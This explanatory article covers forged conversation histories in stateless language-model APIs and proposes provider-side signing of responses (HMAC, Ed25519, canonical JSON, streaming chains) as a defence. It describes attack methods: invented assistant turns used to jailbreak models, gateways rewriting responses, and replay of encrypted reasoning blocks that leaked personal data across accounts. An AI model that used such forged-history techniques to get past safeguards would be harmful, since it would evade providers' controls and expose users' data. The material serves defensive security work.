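# Signing model responses and verifying them on the provider's servers, as a defence against forged conversation histories

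## How conversation history reaches a model, and how it can be forged

Signed conversation history is a proposed safeguard for commercial language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The provider, the company that runs the model, attaches a short cryptographic tag to every response and checks that tag when the response comes back in a later request. The check is meant to detect forged responses. With many of the interfaces that providers sell, the provider's servers don't keep the conversation between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole record again with every new question. Whoever assembles that record can add text that the model never produced, and the model will process it as its own earlier answers.

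### What a request contains

Developers reach a model through an application programming interface (API). Their program sends text to the provider's server, and the server sends back the model's answer. The program sends this text as an ordered list of messages, called a transcript or history. Each message has content and a role, which is a label for its source.

The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, distinguishes five message roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine or a code runner. Assistant messages, also called assistant turns, come from the model. Other providers often have no developer role, and their customers write instructions under the system label.

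Roles also determine which instructions take priority. Under the Model Spec, a system message outranks a developer message, which outranks a user message, while assistant and tool messages carry no authority. Under these rules, an invented assistant turn cannot give the model orders. It can still steer the model, because a model continues the conversation it is given and earlier answers serve as precedents for later ones. The application, not the model, sets the role of each message.

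An API is stateless if its server keeps no conversation between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes how a client (the customer's program) holds a conversation with Claude. The client sends a first question and gets a response. To continue, it adds the response to its list as an assistant message, adds the next user message, and sends all three. By the tenth question, the request holds nineteen messages. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) points out that this resent transcript is the only "memory" most chat systems have.

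Statelessness suits providers because any server can handle any request and the provider doesn't have to store the conversation. It also suits many developers. The software around a model, called a harness, now does much of the work, including assembling the transcript, running the model's tools and storing sessions. A harness that holds the transcript can trim or rearrange it freely.

The alternative is server-held history, where the provider stores the conversation and the client refers to it by an identifier. Google's *Getting started* recommends this mode for Gemini, but Google also offers a stateless mode, in which the client must resend everything the model generated exactly as received. OpenAI offers both modes, and Anthropic has a version of server-held history in beta.

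### A three-message request, and a forged one

Suppose a person asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra", and the person then asks how many people live there. The second request contains three messages: a user message with the original question, an assistant message with "Canberra", and a user message with the follow-up. The model should reply with a figure a little under half a million.

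Suppose someone changes the middle message to "Sydney" before the request goes out. The list still has three messages, with the same roles in the same order. The model may well reply with a figure above five million, or it may start by apologising for the mistake, even though it never generated "Sydney".

The altered list is a forged transcript, one in which someone other than the model invented or altered an assistant turn. The term implies no bad intent. Anthropic tells developers that "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude", and the Model Spec allows OpenAI's customers to do the same. OpenAI's *Conversation state* teaches the technique with a knock-knock joke in which the guide's writer supplied the assistant's "Who's there?". Developers use invented turns to show a model the kind of answer they want, and safety researchers use them to place a model in situations that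 rarely arise on their own.

A related technique, prefill, lets the client write the beginning of the model's next answer. Anthropic's API accepts prefill only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for later ones. This restriction applies only to the last message in the list, so a client can still write any earlier assistant turn.

The model cannot tell whether it generated "Canberra" or "Sydney" because of how the list of messages becomes input. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, explains that software flattens the messages into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), usually with special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The software puts the assistant marker in front of whatever text occupies the assistant's place. If a person types "Canberra" there, the sequence is identical to the one that the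 model's own "Canberra" would give. The model computes its reply from that sequence and its fixed weights, and neither shows which earlier text the model generated.

In the format of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, for example, a newly generated answer ends with a special stop marker. OpenAI instructs developers to replace that marker with the ordinary end-of-message marker when they save the answer to the history, and in general to drop the model's reasoning once it has given a final answer. As a result, the next request no longer contains the few traces that generation left in the text.

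A model can still guess whether text attributed to it is its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They used everyday either-or questions on which a model's preference stayed the same across seven phrasings. They inserted text in the model's name that argued for one side, then asked the model whether any of its earlier content was not its own. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions that went against its preference, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged an untouched conversation. With the strongest prompting, it caught 95 per cent of the cases in which the researchers had tampered with its reasoning.

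Those numbers are respectable for guesses, but they depend heavily on someone asking. When Wang and colleagues gave models altered conversations and simply told them to continue, the models almost never remarked on the alteration. The models also relied on shallow cues. Writing style mattered a great deal, and in one set of transcripts Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had inserted by accident. On transcripts of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Newer models may do better, but they would still be inferring authorship from style, and a one-word answer like "Sydney" has hardly any style to judge.

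### Who might forge a transcript

How much a defence achieves depends on who is forging, because the possible forgers control quite different things.

The API customer is the person or company that holds the account and its secret access key. The customer's software composes the request, so the customer can write every message in it except any that the provider inserts on its own side. The customer also has every genuine response the account has received, and can drop, reorder or resend them. The customer cannot get into the provider's servers or obtain the weights of a model that runs only there, or any cryptographic key that the provider keeps to itself. A check that runs inside the customer's own software offers no protection against forgery, since the customer can remove it.

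An end user of the customer's application normally has no access key and controls only the text of the user messages, while the customer's server keeps the rest. But if the application stores the transcript in the user's browser and accepts it back without checking it, the user can write assistant turns as freely as the customer can. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) found chatbot plugins that do this on about 8,000 websites. The provider cannot tell whether the user or the customer wrote those turns, because the request arrives under the customer's key either way. According to OpenAI's Model Spec, the model in API applications has no way of knowing whether a separate end user exists.

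Intruders can also forge a history. A harness that lets someone resume earlier work has to save the session in a file or database, where malware or another person with access can edit it. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) models such an adversary, who may have compromised a database or the software in front of it, or may write to a memory that several agents share. This forger may have no access key and may never contact the provider, because they can edit the stored text and wait for the victim's software to send it. Malware that also steals the access key can do everything the customer can. The customer is the victim of these attacks and would welcome a check.

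The last party is the gateway, a service between client and provider that forwards, routes or rewrites requests. Developers use gateways to manage keys, switch between models, cut costs and keep working when one provider fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). The same paper cites Liu and colleagues, who found malicious gateways in operation. A typical gateway authenticates the caller, selects an account with a provider and passes the request on. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that the full request and response exist as plaintext inside the gateway.

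A gateway can therefore change the history on its way to the model and the answer on its way back. Changing the answer is worse because the client unknowingly saves the altered version, so a forged turn enters the history even though nobody on the client's side changed anything. If the answer was an instruction to run a command, the client may also have run it by then. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) addresses these silent changes and proposes that providers sign their responses. If the gateway uses its own account, the provider also sees it as the API customer.

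### Hashes, MACs, signatures and authenticated encryption

Four standard tools of cryptography bear on the problem.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same digest, and finding two different inputs with the same digest is computationally infeasible. Giovanny and colleagues use digests to protect stored histories. Their software saves a digest of the history at the end of each turn, recomputes it before the next, and restores the last clean version if the two differ. In their tests it caught all 126 alterations for each model, with no false alarms. But computing a hash requires no secret, so a forger who can rewrite both the history and the saved digest can make them match. The digest therefore has to be stored somewhere the forger cannot write.

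A message authentication code (MAC) removes that restriction with a secret key. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key *k* and the message *m*. The checker holds the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. Someone without *k* cannot produce a valid tag for a new message, even after collecting any number of messages with their tags, so the tag can travel with the message even where an attacker can read and alter both. The drawback is that anyone who can check a tag can also create one, because both operations use the same key.

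Digital signatures separate the ability to sign a message from the ability to verify its signature. The signer keeps a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. Only the holder of *sk* can compute the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for a message *m*, but anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) to check whether *s* is valid for *m*.

Authenticated encryption hides data and protects it against changes in one operation. Decrypting the result with the key gives either the original data or an error. This is useful when a provider wants the client to carry data that the client should not read. OpenAI's API gives clients the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form to send back.

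All of this concerns changes to a text, not whether the text was correct to begin with. Giovanny and colleagues make the formal point that a system can correctly store and sign a false premise. If the model itself had answered "Sydney", a tag on that answer would be valid.

### The Microsoft proposal of 2025

In March 2025, Russinovich and Salem clearly stated the idea of applying these tools to chat histories in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*. They argued that forged histories stem from a single design decision, which is to have clients supply the entire conversation with each request, so that AI systems inherently trust whatever history arrives. In their tests, an invented assistant turn led nearly every model they tried to produce material it should have withheld.

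They offered two remedies. The provider could keep the history on its own servers, though they expected the cost of storing every user's chats to limit this. Or it could sign the history to detect any unauthorised change, which they called the more scalable approach. A companion Microsoft post by Russinovich, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, describes the provider signing histories with a secret key and validating the signatures on later requests. The paper refers to digital signatures, but since the provider both creates and checks them, a MAC would be enough.

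Russinovich and Salem gave no figures for the overhead of either remedy. Their ranking is still plausible, because a tag takes up a few dozen bytes and the client handles the storage. Giovanny and colleagues cite measurements from related systems that are consistent with this ranking. Checking stored state against hashes lengthened the whole process by 2 to 4 per cent, and a protocol that signs every change of state took a median of under five milliseconds.

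Microsoft's post also states that Copilot and ChatGPT are not susceptible, because they hold the conversation on their own servers. This applies to the ChatGPT application but does not extend to OpenAI's API, as the knock-knock joke demonstrates.

Russinovich and Salem proposed both remedies mainly for models that run behind an API. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights controls its input completely, and no provider checks it. For that case, they suggested modifying the model to reject any history with an invalid signature. Whoever has the weights could probably train that behaviour out again, and the Microsoft post concedes that the problem is difficult to address completely for open models.

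The proposal is only a sketch, even for models behind an API. The paper's two sentences on signing don't specify what a tag should cover, or what the server should do with an assistant turn that has no tag because a developer wrote it for a legitimate reason.

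## Signing a response and verifying it on the next request

Russinovich and Salem left the protocol itself to whoever would build it. Its core is short. Take the person who asked for the capital of Australia, and a provider that uses a MAC:

1. The model generates "Canberra", and the server applies any filters that may still change the text.
2. The server writes the assistant message in canonical form, a fixed way of turning a message into bytes. Call these bytes *m*.
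3. The server computes the tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) with a secret key *k*.
4. The server returns the message and *t* to the client.
5. The client saves both and sends both back with the follow-up question.
6. The server writes the returned message in canonical form, which gives *m′*, and computes *t′* = MAC(*k*, *m′*).
7. The server compares *t′* with *t*.
8. If they match, the server strips off the tag and passes the transcript to the model. If they differ, it holds the transcript back. (Whether it then rejects the request or only marks the turn as unverified is for the API's specification to settle.)

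If someone has replaced "Canberra" with "Sydney" on the client, the server computes *t′* over different bytes and the check fails. The server stores nothing about the conversation between steps 4 and 6, so the API stays stateless. The only thing it has to keep is *k*, and any machine with *k* can check a response that another machine generated. With a digital signature, the server would run Sign(*sk*, *m*) in step 3 and Verify(*pk*, *m′*, *s*) in place of steps 6 and 7.

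The order in step 1 matters because the tag has to cover what the client receives. If a filter removed a phone number after the server had computed the tag, an honest client would fail the check on its next request.

Step 7 is easy to get wrong because an ordinary string comparison stops at the first byte that differs, so its running time reveals how many leading bytes of a guess are right. An attacker who could measure that time precisely could find a 32-byte tag one byte at a time, with at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 different guesses. A comparison function that always takes the same time prevents this. In 2010, Simon Willison pointed to this flaw in Keyczar, a cryptography library from Google, and noticed it in signing code proposed for the web framework Django.

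### Unforgeability under chosen messages

Cryptographers define the security of a MAC through a game. A referee picks a random secret key. The attacker submits messages of their choice, one at a time, and receives a valid tag for each before choosing the next. The attacker then produces a message *m*\* and a tag *t*\*, and wins if *t*\* is valid for *m*\* and *m*\* is not one of the messages submitted earlier. A MAC is unforgeable under chosen messages if no attacker with feasible computing power wins with more than a negligible probability. The definition for digital signatures is the same, except that the attacker also gets the public key.

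Letting the attacker choose which messages get tagged is fairly realistic for an API, because a customer who wants a tag on a particular sentence can ask the model to repeat it, and the model usually will. The customer can collect millions of tags this way, but unforgeability means that they don't help in tagging a sentence that the provider's servers have never returned. The customer therefore can't get a valid tag for a sentence that the model refuses to write however they ask.

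If the model will write a message on request, such as "Sydney", the customer can get it with a valid tag in one conversation and paste both into another. This doesn't count as a forgery under the definition, because the referee tagged that message earlier. A valid tag on *m* shows that the provider returned exactly this message at some point while *k* was in use, but nothing about the conversation it came from unless the provider includes that information in *m*.

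### HMAC-SHA-256 and Ed25519

The standard MAC is HMAC, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, defined for any iterated hash function H:

```
HMAC(k, m) = H( (k ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )
```

Here ‖ joins two strings and ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or. The strings *ipad* and *opad* are the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5C, each repeated to fill one 64-byte block. The inner hash digests the key and the message, and the outer hash digests the key and that result. The outer hash prevents a forgery that a single hash H(*k* ‖ *m*) would allow. With a single hash, someone who has the tag of *m* can compute the tag of a longer message that begins with *m*, without knowing *k*, because a SHA-256 digest is the function's whole internal state when it stops.

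With SHA-256 as H, the tag is 32 bytes long. A provider could shorten it to 16 bytes, since Krawczyk and colleagues recommend keeping at least half of the hash output and at least 80 bits. A 16-byte tag has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and only the provider's servers can check a guess. An attacker who sent a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a one in 10²⁰ chance of succeeding.

Ed25519 is a common choice of digital signature. Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, specify it in terms of points on an elliptic curve, where [*x*]B stands for a fixed point B added to itself *x* times. Going from *x* to [*x*]B is easy and going back is infeasible. The signer derives from the private key a secret number *s* and a secret string *p*, and publishes A = [*s*]B. To sign *m*, the signer computes

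```
r = H(p ‖ m)
R = [r]B
S = r + H(R ‖ A ‖ m) · s   (mod L)
```

where L is a fixed prime and H is SHA-512. The signature consists of R and S, at 32 bytes each. A verifier computes *h* = H(R ‖ A ‖ *m*) and checks that [S]B equals R + [*h*]A, up to a constant factor. The equation holds because S is *r* + *h*·*s*, and the verifier never needs *s*.

An Ed25519 signature is twice as long as an HMAC tag, but anyone with the 32-byte public key can verify it. A large enough quantum computer would break Ed25519, as Josefsson and Liusvaara acknowledge. HMAC doesn't depend on elliptic curves and has no comparable weakness.

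Using a signature instead of an HMAC can reduce the provider's risk from stolen keys. Every server that checks an HMAC tag must hold *k*, and anyone who copies *k* from one of them can create a valid tag for any text. With Ed25519, a server that only checks tags needs just the public key, which can't be used to create them, so the provider can keep the private key on the machines that sign. The benefit depends on the provider's set-up, since the same machines may well check incoming turns and sign outgoing ones.

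Under either scheme, the provider should change keys regularly. Krawczyk and colleagues note that this limits the damage from an exposed key, and that breaking a MAC does no harm to messages authenticated in the past, whereas breaking a cipher exposes old secrets. Conversation histories benefit less from this property of MACs than most messages do, because a coding session can sit on a developer's disk for weeks before the server checks its tags again. If *k* leaks in the meantime, the provider can no longer tell genuine old turns from new forgeries and has to stop trusting every tag made with *k*.

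Anyone who can check a MAC tag can also create one, but this drawback hardly matters when the provider checks only its own output. The provider has no need to forge its own history, because it already controls everything that reaches the model. A signature becomes useful when someone else wants to check the text, such as a customer who distrusts a gateway or another company that hosts the same model. *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019), by the security firm Latacora, also recommends a MAC for ordinary software unless there is a good reason to use a signature, because developers have many more ways to get signatures wrong.

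Providers that already protect part of their responses also seem to do so without digital signatures. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes a cryptographer's tests of the field that Anthropic calls a "signature" on its models' hidden reasoning. The tests found no sign of a digital signature, only what looked like authenticated encryption.

### Canonical form

The steps above assume that an unchanged message gives the same bytes both times. With JSON, the text format that most model APIs use, this is not automatic. A server might send

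```
{"role": "assistant", "content": "Canberra"}
```

and get back

```
{"content":"Canberra","role":"assistant"}
```

because the client's software read the message into memory, stored it and wrote it out again. Any JSON parser treats the two as the same message. A hash function doesn't: one is 44 bytes long and the other 41, and their digests have nothing in common. Without a remedy, honest clients would fail the check all the time.

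The rules in Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* convert either version to the shorter one. Software that follows the scheme removes spaces between elements and sorts named fields, including those in nested objects, but keeps lists in their original order. It writes each character in one standard way and does the same for numbers, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. It then encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text.

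The client doesn't have to follow any of these rules, because the server canonicalises the JSON before it computes a tag. The client can store and send the JSON in any form that preserves every character of the content. Unicode, the standard character set, can represent "é" as one character or as "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but JCS keeps them distinct, so verification fails if a harness converts one into the other. It also fails if a harness trims a blank line at the end of an answer.

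Numbers create the opposite risk, that two different messages get the same tag. JCS treats numbers as double-precision values, which can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. Software that applies the rules carelessly would turn 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992. If a model wrote such a number into a tool call as an account number, a forger could change its last digit without affecting the tag. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long numbers as strings. They also forbid repeated field names within an object. If a message had two "content" fields, the software that checks the tag might read one while the software that builds the model's input reads the other. A provider can guard against both problems by building the model's input from the canonical bytes it has just checked instead of from the client's original text.

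To avoid needing a canonical form, Latacora recommends formatting the JSON in any way, computing an HMAC over those exact bytes, and sending the bytes with the tag attached. The receiver checks the tag before parsing anything. JSON Web Signature, a widely used standard, works similarly and encodes the data as plain letters and digits, so that software along the way has no reason to reformat it.

This is awkward for model APIs because the harness needs to read the answer, display it and run the tool calls in it. The provider would have to either make the harness decode the block or send the text twice. If it sends the text twice, a returned turn contains a readable copy and a protected copy, and the server must use only the protected one. Signing a canonical form requires more care on the server but keeps the message in its ordinary format, so it is probably the better choice for an interface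 that thousands of existing programs already use.

### Fields joined without separators

Canonical JSON also preserves the boundaries between a message's fields. This matters because a MAC or signature covers a single string of bytes, and a provider usually wants to protect several fields.

EigenAI is a model API from the company EigenLabs that returns a 65-byte signature with every response. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, the signed text consists of four components joined with nothing between them:

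```
chain_id + model_id + prompt + output
```

The chain_id identifies a blockchain network (1 for the main one). The prompt is the content of all the request's messages joined without separators, so "Hello" and "World" become "HelloWorld".

Suppose a person asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model unhelpfully answers "Not Sydney". EigenAI signs

```
1gpt-oss-120b-f16What is the capital of Australia?Not Sydney
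```

Suppose someone edits the record by moving "Not " to the end of the prompt, leaving "Sydney" as the output. The four components still join into the same string, so the signature is still valid, but the record now shows that the model answered "Sydney". The signing procedure also puts the length of the whole text in front, but the edit doesn't change that length.

A successful check proves that the concatenation of the model, prompt and output is authentic, which is weaker than EigenLabs's promise that all three are. It doesn't show where the prompt ends and the output begins. A customer who checks a response against their own saved request is safe enough, since they know where their prompt ended. The ambiguity is dangerous for a provider that receives a history back from a client, because it has to rely on the client's record. The signed text also leaves out the roles. A forger can relabel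 a user message in the request as an assistant turn without changing the signature, so this format could not protect a history from forged turns even if EigenLabs added separators.

Amazon made this mistake in the first version of its scheme for signing requests to its cloud services, which sorted a request's parameters, joined their names and values without separators, and computed HMAC over the result. *AWS signature version 1 is insecure* explains that foo=bar and foob=ar therefore have the same tag, so an attacker can get a tag on a harmless request and attach it to another, even though HMAC itself is sound. Foundry's *Encode Packed Collision* documents the same problem in programs for the Ethereum blockchain, where packing "a" with "bc" gives the same bytes as packing "ab" with "c", and rates its severity as high.

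A signer can mark the boundaries between fields in several ways. It can put each field's length in front of it. In the Australian example, the prompt and output are 33 and 10 characters long before the edit and 37 and 6 after it, so the edit would change the signed text. NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions*, a US government standard, defines TupleHash, a function that hashes a list of strings so that the result depends on where each string begins and ends. Phala, another service that signs model responses, hashes the request and the response separately and signs the two digests with a colon between them, which leaves only one way to split the text. In canonical JSON, quotation marks and field names mark the boundaries.

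### Streaming

Most APIs can stream an answer, which means the server sends it in small chunks while the model is still generating. HMAC processes its input in order, so the server can add each chunk to the calculation as it sends it, without holding any back, and attach the finished tag to the last chunk. Ed25519 in its basic form hashes the message twice, and the second hash includes R, which depends on the first, so the server has to keep the whole answer in memory until the end or sign a digest of it.

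A client that wants to check the stream itself needs more structure. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a protocol in which the provider signs each answer for the client's benefit. (AEX stands for Attestation EXtension.) It starts from *r*, a SHA-256 digest of the client's request in canonical form. A second digest, *e*, covers the request as the provider actually ran it, for instance with default settings filled in. If nothing changed, *e* equals *r*. For the chunks C₁ to Cₙ, the server then computes

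```
chain₀ = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1" ‖ r ‖ e)
Hᵢ     = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1" ‖ i ‖ JCS(Cᵢ))
chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)
```

The labels in quotation marks prevent a digest made for one purpose from being accepted as a digest made for another. The last value, chainₙ, is the output commitment. The server puts this commitment and the number of chunks into an attestation, signs it with Ed25519 and attaches it to the final chunk.

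Suppose "Canberra" arrives as "Can", "ber" and "ra". The client hashes the three chunks and compares its own chain₃ with the signed one. If a gateway drops "ber", the client computes a different Hᵢ for the second position, which changes every later value. Swapping or adding chunks has the same effect. Because the chain begins with the request's digest, the same three chunks in answer to a different question give a different result. If the stream ends without an attestation, the client knows it was cut short. One signature covers all the chunks, whereas signing each chunk of a 500-chunk answer separately would add 32,000 bytes. The provider can also sign an intermediate value of the chain as a checkpoint, so that a client whose connection fails halfway can still verify the text up to that point.

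Guan designed AEX for clients that check responses and for gateways that change them openly, with signed receipts. A provider that checks returned histories can't use it directly. The client joins the chunks into one message before saving them, and AEX treats any such regrouping as a change to the output. For example, "Canberra" in one piece produces a different chain from "Can", "ber", "ra".

For answers that arrive whole, AEX has a simpler commitment, SHA-256("AEX-RESP-V1" ‖ JCS(O)), where O is the complete response without its attestation. This doesn't suit verification on the next request either, because O includes an identifier and the reason the model stopped, and clients normally keep only the message. A tag meant for the next request should cover the assembled message in the form the client will send back. A provider could send this tag and an AEX attestation in the same final chunk.

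Guan built a prototype and timed it on a single machine, with a simulator in place of a model. The prototype ran five scenarios 20 times each, and all 100 runs passed verification. For a plain, unstreamed answer, the gateway took a median of 0.495 milliseconds to verify the attestation, and the client had the complete answer after 2.287 milliseconds. Verifying a streamed answer with a checkpoint took 0.843 milliseconds. Verification was slowest, at 1.491 milliseconds, when an intermediary had rewritten a stream. The streamed answers took about 243 milliseconds to complete, but 240 of those were pauses that Guan had inserted.

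These low figures come from a limited test. Every scenario used attestations, so there is no figure for the same call without them. The verifier also fetched the public keys again in each run, which a provider that checks its own tags would never do. The figures are believable as a rough indication that the cryptography takes around a millisecond.

### Signing every stage of a turn

The scheme so far protects only what the model wrote. A more ambitious design, modelled on JSON Web Tokens, also signs what the model received. Many websites give the browser one of these tokens, a piece of signed data, at login. The browser sends the token with each later request, and the site checks the signature instead of looking up a stored session. A provider can check a signed conversation history in much the same way.

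The design must use cryptography to prevent the user from altering the text or the signatures. It must protect the entire exchange, meaning the prompt, the answer and, where available, the model's reasoning. Verification must be lightweight and require no per-user storage.

To meet them, the server turns each stage of a turn into a block and signs it with an algorithm of the Ed25519 family. Except for the opening prompt, each block's signed data includes the signature of an earlier block, its predecessor. Several blocks may share a predecessor, so the structure can branch. To check a history, the server verifies every signature and confirms that no signature occurs twice, that exactly one block lacks a predecessor, and that every other block's predecessor is present. It then goes through the structure again to rule out loops.

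Unlike independent tags, back-references reveal when a block has been cut from the middle of a conversation or brought in from another one, because some block then refers to one that is missing. Someone can still cut off the end undetected, since the remaining blocks form a smaller but valid braid. A signature on a prompt also proves less than a signature on an answer, because the server can attest that the prompt arrived with the request but not who wrote it.

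The weakest part of the design is its handling of keys. It calls for a short-lived private key, which limits what a thief could do with it, but the server that handles the next request must know which public key to trust. If the client supplies that key along with the history, a forger can generate a new key pair, sign an invented conversation and send the matching public key. The provider would have to either keep a record of its short-lived keys, which is in tension with the rule against storage, or certify each one with a long-lived key, which brings back the risk of a long-lived key being stolen. An HMAC key that the provider changes every few weeks would be simpler.

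Latacora also criticises JSON Web Tokens because software has to parse a token's header before it can check anything. A provider that checks only its own tags can fix the algorithm in advance, so the only header it needs is a short identifier for the key.

### The cost of a 200-turn session

Agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools repeatedly, produce the longest histories. Suppose a session has 200 assistant turns of 2,000 bytes each (roughly 500 tokens), and each turn comes with another 6,000 bytes of tool results and user messages. The finished transcript is 1.6 megabytes.

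JSON can't hold raw binary data, so the server writes each tag in Base64, which uses four characters for every three bytes. The times below depend on three further assumptions: one processor core hashes 500 megabytes a second, an Ed25519 verification takes 50 microseconds on top of the hashing, and the server rechecks every assistant turn on each request.

| | HMAC-SHA-256 | Ed25519 |
|---|---|---|
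| One tag | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| One tag in Base64 | 44 bytes | 88 bytes |
| 200 tags in the finished transcript | 8,800 bytes | 17,600 bytes |
| Share of the transcript's length | 0.55% | 1.1% |
| Tags uploaded during the whole session | 0.88 MB | 1.75 MB |
| Checking the last request | 0.8 ms | 11 ms |
| Checking all 200 requests | 0.08 s | 1.1 s |

The session totals are much larger because a stateless client resends the whole conversation with each request. The second request carries one earlier assistant turn, the third carries two and the last carries 199, so the client sends 19,900 tags in total. The tags are still a tiny fraction of the upload, since the client also sends about 159 megabytes of conversation. They take up none of the model's context because the server removes them before it builds the input.

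For the last request, the server hashes 199 × 2,000 = 398,000 bytes, which takes 0.8 milliseconds at the assumed speed. HMAC's extra blocks add perhaps a tenth to that. Writing the messages in canonical form could easily take longer than hashing them, since it would take 4 milliseconds at 100 megabytes a second. With Ed25519, the server spends nearly all the time on the 199 separate verifications. If it signed three blocks in every turn, as in the braid, the last request would need about 600 verifications, or 30 milliseconds, and the finished transcript would contain about 53,000 bytes of signatures.

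A model that generates 100 tokens a second takes five seconds to produce a 500-token turn. Even the slowest of these checks would add less than one per cent to that time, and HMAC, including conversion to canonical form, would add about a tenth of one per cent.

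## What current commercial APIs sign, and what they leave unsigned

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already use something close to this protocol. Their servers attach a cryptographically protected block to many responses, the client sends the block back with a later request, and the server checks it. The block protects the hidden reasoning that the model writes before it answers, but the answer itself is sent as ordinary, unprotected text.

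*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) explains why providers built these reasoning blocks. A model that pauses to call a tool needs its earlier reasoning when the result arrives, and providers would rather have the client keep that reasoning than store it themselves. Providers also want to keep the reasoning secret, because competitors could train their own models on it, and to stop customers from editing it to steer the model.

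Signed histories are also meant to stop such edits, so the blocks are good evidence that signing responses is practical. However, the blocks are much larger than HMAC tags. At the four bytes per token assumed earlier, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take up 8,000 bytes, or about 10,700 characters in Base64 before encryption adds anything, compared with 44 characters for an HMAC tag.

### What each provider returns

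A response from Claude may begin with a thinking block. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, one field of this block holds a readable summary of the reasoning or is empty, and another, `signature`, holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the client sends the block back, the server decrypts that copy and builds the model's input from it. If the API returned the readable field empty, the server ignores any text the client adds there. Anthropic in effect sends the text twice, once for people and once in protected form for the server, so it doesn't need a canonical form.

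Anthropic requires clients to return these thinking blocks while the model is in the middle of using tools. Once the model has finished its answer, the client may leave out the reasoning from earlier turns, but it may not remove a block from between two that it keeps. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, if the client has edited the thinking blocks in the latest assistant message or dropped some of them, the API returns error 400 (bad request) with a message that the blocks "cannot be modified". A truncated, altered or empty signature produces the same error code, with a message that the signature is invalid.

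OpenAI returns a reasoning item with a field named `encrypted_content`. Willison (2026) prints an example in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a short commentary on the paper of the same name. The request had options set to return the encrypted reasoning and not to store the response. The returned item had an identifier, an empty list where readable content would go, and a long string of random-looking characters. Developers are supposed to send that string back unread on the next turn.

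Google attaches a thought signature to Gemini's function calls (tool calls). Google's *Thought signatures* requires clients to send back the first function call in each step of the current turn with its signature. The current turn starts at the latest user message that isn't a function result, and it can contain several steps. If a required signature is missing, Gemini 3 models return error 400 with a message that identifies the call.

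| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected field | `signature` in a thinking block | `encrypted_content` in a reasoning item | `thought_signature` on a function call |
| When to send it back | While the model is using tools; optional afterwards | On the next turn | With the first function call in each step of the current turn |
| Known to cause an error | Altering it, or dropping only some of the latest blocks | Altering it | Omitting it |
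| Date of the evidence | October to December 2026 | May to August 2026 | Gemini 3 documentation, 2026 |

### Green's tests

The cryptographer Matthew Green tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's blocks in May 2026 and reported the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. The main string in a block grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning, which suggests that it contains the reasoning itself rather than a digest or an identifier. Any change to the string produced an error. Both observations fit authenticated encryption. The protected fields in Anthropic's blocks also authenticate one another, so a client can't swap in a field from another block.

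Green guessed that OpenAI uses Fernet, an open format that combines encryption with an HMAC-SHA-256 tag. The example Willison printed supports this. A Fernet token starts with a version byte, 80 in hexadecimal, followed by an eight-byte timestamp. The start of Willison's string decodes to that byte and a time on 11 August 2026, the date of his post. If the format is Fernet, OpenAI's servers already give every reasoning item the kind of MAC that a signed history would need.

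Green then tried replaying unaltered blocks in other contexts. Both APIs accepted them in other sessions, including sessions under a different account. OpenAI's API also accepted them across models, while Anthropic's was stricter. Acceptance alone doesn't prove that a block reached the model, but in one test it clearly did. GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number in one session, and when Green replayed the block from that session in a new one under another account, the model wrote out the same number unprompted.

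Green inferred from this that each provider probably uses one global key to protect the reasoning for all its customers, including those who have asked it to retain no data. But the tests show only that the servers didn't check which account a block came from. A provider could use many keys and have each block identify its key, though a single key is the simpler explanation. Either way, a valid block proved that the provider had made it, but not for whom or in which conversation.

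Green reported these findings to both companies. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the results, and Green's scripts arrived too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications in replay but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought this decision was fair but still urged both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

### The August 2026 disclosure and the fixes

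In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues confirmed that reasoning blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been portable between sessions, users and models. This let outsiders recover hidden reasoning, including passwords and personal data from session logs that developers had published. All three companies acknowledged the report before publication and deployed fixes, after which the researchers could no longer reproduce their results.

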